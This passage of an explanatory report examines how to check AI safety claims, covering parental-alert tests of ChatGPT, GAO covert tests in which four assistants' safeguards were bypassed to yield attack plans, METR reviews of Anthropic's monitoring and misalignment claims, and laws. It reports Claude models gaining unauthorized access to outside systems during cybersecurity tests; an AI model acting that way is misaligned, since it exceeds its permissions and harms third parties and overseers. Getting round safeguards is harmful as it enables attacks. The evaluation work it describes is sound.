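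Even that small number is informative. If there were 13 such accounts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that would trigger an alert is 21%. Even at that bound, the system would miss about four out of five such conversations, which parents who read OpenAI's announcement would not expect.

OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. It first checks the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and says this can take several hours. The objection is serious because the feature may not have been running during the tests. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert, but the check may take longer than that. A tester could settle this by waiting a full day after linking, recording when the parent's account first shows the link as complete, and then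 running the same conversations.

The test should also allow time for the alert to arrive. OpenAI says it has committed to notifying parents with linked accounts in under an hour if there is "perceived risk". The deadline makes this a better claim than most, but "perceived" weakens it. If a classifier misses a suicidal message, OpenAI could argue that no risk was perceived and that it kept its commitment, even though the parent never received an alert. In an earlier description of the feature, quoted by the Institute, OpenAI made a weaker promise, to send notifications only "in limited high-risk situations".

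Fowler reports four alerts across the Institute's broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of a single message. Four alerts are too few to establish this, but they show why testers need both new and old accounts. A tester who used only new accounts would have reported that alerts never arrive. Using only old accounts would have hidden the possibility that a teenager who mentions a crisis for the first time may not trigger an alert.

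#### Disputes about what OpenAI promised

OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from several signals and move teenagers who registered as adults into the teen mode. Over a week, the Institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, hinting that the user was a teenager and eventually writing that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts. OpenAI responded that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The test lasted only one week, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. Fowler objects that a week is a long time for a child to go without the full protections, which is a good criticism of the promise itself.

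The argument about Study Hours is similar. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is supposed to guide students through problems. Testers could easily leave Study mode, and a button offering the answer appeared 43% of the time. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately let students leave, after consulting teenagers and education experts. Its help page says the setting controls when eligible new chats *start* in Study mode. The Institute's finding doesn't contradict that wording, but it does show that the feature is weaker than many parents would assume.

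The Institute also requires ChatGPT to pass 95% of prompts on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. OpenAI never promised to meet that standard, so the result supports the Institute's "unacceptable risk" rating but doesn't refute any claim the company made. The Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has complete editorial independence. Its campaign to keep teenagers off ChatGPT is another reason to want to see the full set of prompts and replies. This is still the most informative of the year's four tests, because it repeated the prompts and used clinical judgments made in advance.

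### Safety Not Found

A second nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested many of the same promises in its November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful. The share rose to 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis.

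Newsroom America's summary doesn't give the number of responses behind the 41%. If it was 41 out of 100 independent responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 51%. If it was 492 out of 1,200, the interval runs from about 38% to 44%. "Almost all cases" could likewise mean nine cases out of ten or 290 out of 300. The summary includes no response from OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation of the linking delay had been public since October, so a reader should check whether the Center waited for its accounts to finish linking. If it didn't, the two nonprofits' results on alerts may share the same flaw and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

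A large number of test responses can come from a small number of prompts, as in the Center's earlier work. In 2025 it invented three 13-year-olds, each interested in a different dangerous subject, and wrote 20 prompts for each (Education Week, 2025). That makes 60 prompts, but the Center reported on 1,200 responses. Commbox's *Fake friend*, which reproduces the key findings, explains that the researchers sent the prompts to ChatGPT's API multiple times, and 1,200 responses would be 20 per prompt. The researchers judged 638 of the responses harmful, or 53%. Repeating the prompts shows how consistently ChatGPT handles those 60, but not how it handles everything else that teenagers ask.

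The API also leaves out what OpenAI adds around the model in the consumer app, so OpenAI could object that the 53% was measured on a product that no 13-year-old uses. According to PBS, it responded at the time that its work on the problem was ongoing. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, used the API to develop prompts in seven risk areas, then had trained people send them through the consumer app from a child's account while watching the linked parent's inbox for alerts. This method keeps much of the API's speed and still tests the alerts in the app that families use. Because the researchers refined the prompts to get past the safeguards, their results can show which risks the alerts miss, but not how many real conversations go unreported.

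Press coverage of the 2025 test also overstated one of its findings. The Center counted follow-up suggestions in 297 of the harmful responses (47%), but said that only "some" of these drew the user further into a harmful subject. Education Week left out "some" and wrote that 47% led to a follow-up message that encouraged further harmful behavior, so its readers couldn't tell that the figure counted all follow-up suggestions, not just the dangerous ones.

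When OpenAI claimed that its newer models were safer, the Center tested again. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the Center sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful responses. A comparison like this is stronger evidence than either model's own rate, because unusually hard prompts are equally hard for both models. The 53% from 2025 and the 41% from 2026 can't be compared this way unless the Center used the same prompts, scoring rules and surface in both years.

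The Center argues that the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail "even once". That is a reasonable demand, but OpenAI could fall short of it without having made a false claim. If OpenAI promised only to reduce the risk, a tester would need to compare the failure rates with and without the safeguards to show that the promise was false.

### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, to the public that November. The GAO chose two scenarios, an explosive attack intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the power grid intended to cause economic harm. Every assistant's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but all four assistants still produced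 information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was usable.

The developers didn't know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them. To avoid choosing products that suited its conclusion, the GAO picked the four most used assistants as of April 2026 and assigned each one to a scenario at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The public results identify the assistants only as Platforms A to D.

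The GAO got past the safeguards in all four of its attempts, but that doesn't mean they fail 100% of the time. It tested each assistant only once, and each test was a long effort by people determined to succeed. The results don't show how often a less skilled person would succeed, and the GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, left out that qualification when she said a terrorist could get a plan in less than 12 hours. The results also don't provide a basis for ranking the assistants, because no assistant faced both scenarios.

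FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with the GAO. The company said that a third had produced benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections toward something less harmful. By that count the safeguards look almost perfect, and Kevin Walsh of the GAO remarked that the company was "almost showing off". But the three categories account for every prompt, and none of them includes the harmful information that the GAO obtained. The company may have been rounding, or some answers may have looked benign separately and become dangerous together. Either way, the result depends on what is counted, as it did for the invented shop. The safeguards failed when the GAO counted whole attempts, even though they did well in the company's count of messages.

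All four companies sent statements to the GAO. They generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that the technology can't stop every misuse. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can be defeated. That is a sensible design. The test shows that the layers around Claude in spring 2026 were not enough to stop the GAO, but it doesn't refute the claim that layers reduce the chance of misuse.

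The companies also said that their products had improved since the tests. This is plausible, because all of them have changed their models and safeguards since the spring, but only a retest could confirm it. The GAO has kept its prompts secret for safety reasons, so it could reuse them without worrying that a developer had used the published report to train a model to refuse those exact messages. However, at least one company has now discussed many of the prompts.

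Walsh concluded that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that operate them. The GAO's evidence supports this conclusion because it is about full control, and a claim of full control is a guarantee.

### From chosen prompts to a failure rate

If a company guarantees that its product won't fail even under hostile use, one failure refutes the guarantee, however hard the tester looked for it. But a search for failures can't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. A tester who keeps rewording a request until the assistant gives in will always end with a failure, whether the assistant gives in once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. Testers should still publish the number of attempts before the first failure, because it helps show how strong the safeguard is.

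A tester can still include difficult messages in an estimate for ordinary use by drawing a random sample of each kind of conversation and weighting the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the tester holds 300 conversations with the invented shop's assistant:

| Kind of conversation | Tested | Broke the refund rule | Share of the shop's real conversations | Contribution to the overall rate |
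|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a refund | 100 | 1 | 90% | 0.90% |
| Customer argues after a refusal | 100 | 5 | 9% | 0.45% |
| Customer tries to deceive the assistant | 100 | 30 | 1% | 0.30% |

The test found 36 breaches in 300 conversations, a raw rate of 12%, but the weighted rate is 1.65%. A journalist who published 12% as the assistant's failure rate would exaggerate it about sevenfold. A shop that tested only plain requests would report 1% and leave out the customers most likely to cost it money.

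A tester with time for another 300 conversations should spend most of them on plain requests. After weighting, the single breach among plain requests contributes the most to the overall rate. It is also the least certain figure, since one failure in 100 leaves rates up to about 4.7% plausible. The 30 breaches in conversations with deceptive customers contribute the least, although they are the most striking result.

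The overall rate depends on the shares of conversations in the fourth column. If deceptive customers made up 5% of conversations instead of 1%, and plain requests 86%, the overall rate would rise to 2.81%. An outsider can estimate these shares by surveying customers, but people who deceive a shop are unlikely to admit it. The shop can count them in its own records.

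## Evidence that only the company can supply, and who can check it

Besides the share of deceptive customers, the shop's records could show how often the assistant requested a refund above $200, whether the payment software rejected every such request, and who could have switched that software off. Test conversations can't reveal who had that access, so an observer has to ask the shop.

### What to request

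| Request | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents, with a list of known exceptions | Which rules code enforces, and where it doesn't | The finished product may differ from the design |
| Logs of the gate's decisions | Whether the gate ran, and how often the model asked for something forbidden | A payment that bypassed the gate leaves no entry |
| Known failures, with the number of conversations searched and the search method | How often the rule fails in real use | A weak search finds few failures |
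| Test sets, scoring rules and checks of the grader | Whether the test resembles real use and the scores are accurate | The company may have tuned the product on the same questions |
| Default settings, and the share of customers who keep them | Whether ordinary customers get the protection | An administrator may be able to change them for everyone |
| A dated history of changes to the model, prompt, tools and code | Which test results still apply | A supplier may have updated the model without telling the company |

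Suppose the shop's gate log for one month contains 40,000 refund requests. The software paid 39,600 automatically, paid 90 more after an employee approved them, and refused 310. The refusals are good evidence that the gate works, and they show that the model often requests too much. If the log contained no refusals, the observer couldn't tell whether the model had never requested too much or nobody had connected the gate.

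The log accounts for 39,690 payments. If the shop's bank recorded 39,702 refunds, 12 of them bypassed the gate. Employees may have issued all 12 by hand, which would not break the promise, but someone who checked only the log would not have known about them.

A count of failures depends heavily on how the company looked for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. That search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in those transcripts, which it came across in August while gathering records for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and companies'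 claims about risk.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Many of the transcripts came from other kinds of work, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate for cybersecurity tests. The second search is still much better evidence than the first, although it relied on Claude to recognize misconduct by Claude.

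### What each level of access can test

| Access | What the reviewer can do | Claims it can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Send messages to the finished product | A guarantee, and a failure rate for the reviewer's own messages | What real customers ask, and which component enforced the rule |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of messages under fixed settings | The model's consistency, its rarer failures and differences between versions | Filters and gates that exist only in the finished product |
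| Logs | Search records of real conversations and actions | A failure rate in real use, and "no known incidents" | Anything the product didn't record |
| Internal systems | Read code and settings, question employees, and run a copy of the product with safeguards on or off | "Enforced by code", and statements about design | Rare failures of the model that nobody has yet triggered |

Reviewers with more access still need the evidence available at the lower levels. A reviewer who reads the payment code can establish that the shop never pays too much, but may not notice that the phone app promises customers money they won't get. The best level also depends on the claim. For checking the refund limit, a day with the code and the list of permissions is more useful than a million conversations. For checking a promise that the assistant explains its refusals honestly, the logs are more useful than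 the code.

A company that advertises an outside evaluation should therefore state what the evaluators could see. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well it could carry out AI research, with 10 business days of API access and the model's reasoning visible. But the assessment, which METR called preliminary, rested mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

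### An assurance case for the refund limit

An assurance case is a written argument that explains how documents and logs together support a claim. Without such an explanation, they don't establish it. The argument starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives the evidence for each. It should also list the doubts that, if correct, would defeat each smaller claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the top claim is about safety.

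The shop's top claim could be that, with the versions in use on December 1, 2026, its assistant cannot cause refunds on one order to total more than $200 unless an employee has already approved the higher amount. The rest of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund the assistant requests goes through the payment software | The assistant's permissions, and a comparison of bank records with the gate log | Another tool or account can also pay customers |
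| The software adds up all refunds on the order | The code, and tests with several small refunds | Two requests arrive together and the software checks both against the old total |
| The order number matches the customer's purchase | Code that takes the number from the customer's account and checks the item | The model can supply a different number |
| Only an employee can record an approval | Permissions on the approval record, and a sample of approvals matched to employees' logins | The model can write to the record |
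| If the refund history is unavailable, the software refuses to pay | A test with the history disconnected | The software treats missing refunds as zero |
| Customers are using the version that the reviewer examined | The record of changes, and a comparison with the running code | Somebody changed the code after the review |

Reviewers can easily overlook how the software handles simultaneous requests. If two requests for $150 arrive together, the software may compare each with a previous total of zero before it records either payment. Both checks then pass, and the customer receives $300. A reviewer can test for this by sending both requests at once to a copy of the system.

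The top claim depends on all six smaller claims, so being fairly sure of each is not enough. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

A company writing its own assurance case may leave out doubts it can't answer, so the reviewer should list doubts before reading the company's list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an example of a company's own case, uses eight numbered claims to support its assessment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, which would defeat that claim.

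OpenAI is also adopting safety cases for its most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it defined them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company called them an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

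In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process for handling models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before employees use it in ordinary work, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

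OpenAI is supposed to stop work if the evidence in its safety case is weak, so a safety case is better than a general promise to take safety seriously. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough, although outside groups also test its most capable models before release. An observer should ask to see a completed safety case and an example of a review that a model failed.

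### When a change voids the evidence

A test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose a shop's assistant gets through 3,000 conversations without breaking the refund rule, which supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. The shop then switches to a new model and runs 300 more conversations, also without a failure. Those 300 conversations support a claim of only fewer than 1 failure in 100 for the new version. The shop can't combine the two tests unless it can show that changing the model doesn't affect how the assistant handles refunds.

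Customers may not notice such a change. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. A company that builds on a supplier's model should therefore record the exact version and ask for notice of updates. These changes should trigger a retest:

| What changed | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to retest |
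|---|---|---|
| The model, even if its name is the same | Any of its answers may now be more or less likely | Failure rates, consistency and resistance to attack |
| The system prompt | A new instruction may make the model follow an old one less often | Every rule that depends on the prompt |
| A tool or permission | The model may have a new way around a gate | The path from message to action, with new attacks |
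| The payment code | The condition may no longer match the promise | Amounts at and just above the limit, and simultaneous requests |
| A classifier or its threshold | Misses and false alarms may both change | Both error rates |
| The customers, languages or countries served | The old sample no longer represents the users | Failure rates among the new users |

Repeating the old tests isn't always enough. If the shop adds a gift voucher tool that lets customers get around the refund limit, the old refund tests may all still pass because none of them includes a request for a voucher.

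Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its framework for severe risks when a model's capabilities change materially or a new integration raises the risk, and that OpenAI reviews the framework at least once every 12 months. A year is too long to rely on test results for an assistant whose prompt changes every week. The bank profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose expire after one month even if nothing changes.

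Companies could reasonably object that a full retest after every edit would delay urgent fixes. They could instead run a short set of tests after each prompt edit and the full set after a change of model or tool. They could also put the most important limits in code, so that prompt edits don't affect the evidence for those limits. Either way, companies should give the version tested and the test date with any failure rate they advertise.

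### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

Anthropic's August risk report shows how access can change an outsider's view. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems would tamper with them or with the organization's decisions. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. This claim is very different from one about a refund limit, but in both cases the company holds most of the evidence.

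Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim for METR in October. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and their best guess was that the company was right about the risk of catastrophic harm, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason may not hold for a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays in place.

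The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring without being able to tell.

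Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not inspect the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had far more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in August that they had not, but admitted that it was less confident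 about this than before.

But readers could check less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to rely on its judgment.

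### Checking confidential evidence

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An ordinary company has other reasons for secrecy. The shop's logs contain customers' names and purchases, and a published system prompt or classifier threshold could help an attacker. If the shop publishes its test questions, a later model may learn the answers in training. These are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't justify refusing to show it to anyone. A company could let a reviewer check it in several ways:

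- The company lists its conversations by number, the reviewer picks some at random, and the company removes the names before handing them over. This stops the company from choosing the best ones.
- The reviewer reads the code at the company's office and publishes only the answers to questions agreed in advance.
- The company publishes a hash of its test set before testing. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code, so a reviewer can later confirm that nobody replaced the questions.
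- The reviewer writes secret test messages and watches the company run them on the current product.
- The contract lets the company redact confidential facts but not conclusions, and lets the reviewer disclose that it did so.

The reviewer's independence matters as much as the method. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees.

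There is nevertheless good evidence that METR is willing to criticize Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. This doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, since METR can't force Anthropic to change anything. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", but the company can withdraw that access because it grants it voluntarily.

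Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but could judge the reasoning for themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she also argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence than audit the companies' arguments. Her preference is persuasive for a risk that nobody has a settled way to measure, but a refund limit is precise enough to audit now.

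### What the law can require

A company can refuse all of these requests unless a contract or a law requires it to comply. In the United States, consumer protection law covers claims about what an ordinary product does. The newer state laws on advanced AI mostly deal with catastrophes.

#### The FTC and advertised accuracy

The FTC alleged that Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a product that was 53% accurate on general material. The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. The order doesn't require any particular accuracy, but Workado would violate it by publishing an unsupported figure, even if the figure later proved correct.

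The agency has since narrowed its approach. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the government's 2025 AI plan told the FTC to reconsider cases that unduly burden innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. It decided that the tool wasn't illegal just because customers could misuse it. But the FTC has continued to pursue false or unsupported claims about AI products. Its proposed order against Air AI, over claims about earnings, refunds and product performance, includes an $18 million judgment. The FTC can therefore still pursue a company for advertising a false or unsupported failure rate, but it probably wouldn't pursue one only because somebody could misuse its assistant.

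In July 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI. Under the draft, a company could be deceiving customers if it steers a product's answers toward aims that it hasn't disclosed and that customers wouldn't expect. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC generally doesn't have the same concern about errors caused by the technology's limits. DiResta notes that a company could still be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how likely those errors are. Companies can reduce the risk by disclosing their aims, but not in fine print, so advertising "never" and putting the exceptions in the terms of service may not be enough.

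The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that it violates free speech because the government would judge which answers are accurate, and that it singles out particular political views. They also argue that the FTC can't use it to override state AI laws, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on developers. In their view, "accurate" can describe a single fact in an answer but has no clear meaning for a model's behavior as a whole.

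This is a strong objection to a general standard of accuracy, but it doesn't help a company that advertises 98% accuracy on a defined task, because anyone with suitable texts can test that claim. The groups themselves accept that the FTC may act on marketing claims and specific false statements that cause commercial harm.

#### Oregon's case against OpenAI

States can enforce their own consumer laws, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies. Oregon sued OpenAI in a county court on November 17, 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state alleges OpenAI broke the Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as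 safe for children while knowing it lacked adequate protections. Oregon is seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion in damages. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October.

Oregon also alleges that users can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and that the product did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI responded that it would keep working with experts and building safeguards, and pointed to its existing parental controls and protections for minors. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

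Oregon's case against OpenAI could produce evidence that outside testers can't get, because each side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other. OpenAI's records could show when each test account finished linking to a parent's account, which was the main dispute about the Youth AI Safety Institute's alert tests. They could also show how many warranted alerts the company failed to send. The allegation about the word "safe" is harder to prove than one about alerts, because Oregon has to establish what parents would understand the word to promise.

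#### Laws on the most advanced models

California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

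OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both this law and the EU's rules for the most capable models. Blockport reports that the framework covers risks that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An assistant that overpays by a few hundred dollars on each order falls far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

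The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

| Law or commitment | Does it reach claims about ordinary product behavior? | What it can produce |
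|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Yes | The evidence behind an advertised claim, and orders against unsupported claims |
| State consumer laws, as in Oregon and Texas | Yes | Company records, damages, and changes to advertising or safeguards |
| California's frontier law | No, only catastrophic risk | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's frontier law | No, only catastrophic risk | Published frameworks and faster incident reports |
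| Illinois's frontier law | No, only catastrophic risk | Independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Not directly, since it concerns internal controls | Outside auditors, if the companies keep their word |

The value of the audits will depend on who conducts them and what standard they use. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one to support independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors. But even a rigorous audit of OpenAI would not cover the payment code of a shop that uses its model. Before buying the assistant, a business that wants to check such code should make sure its contract gives it the right to do so, access to the gate logs, and notice of every model change.
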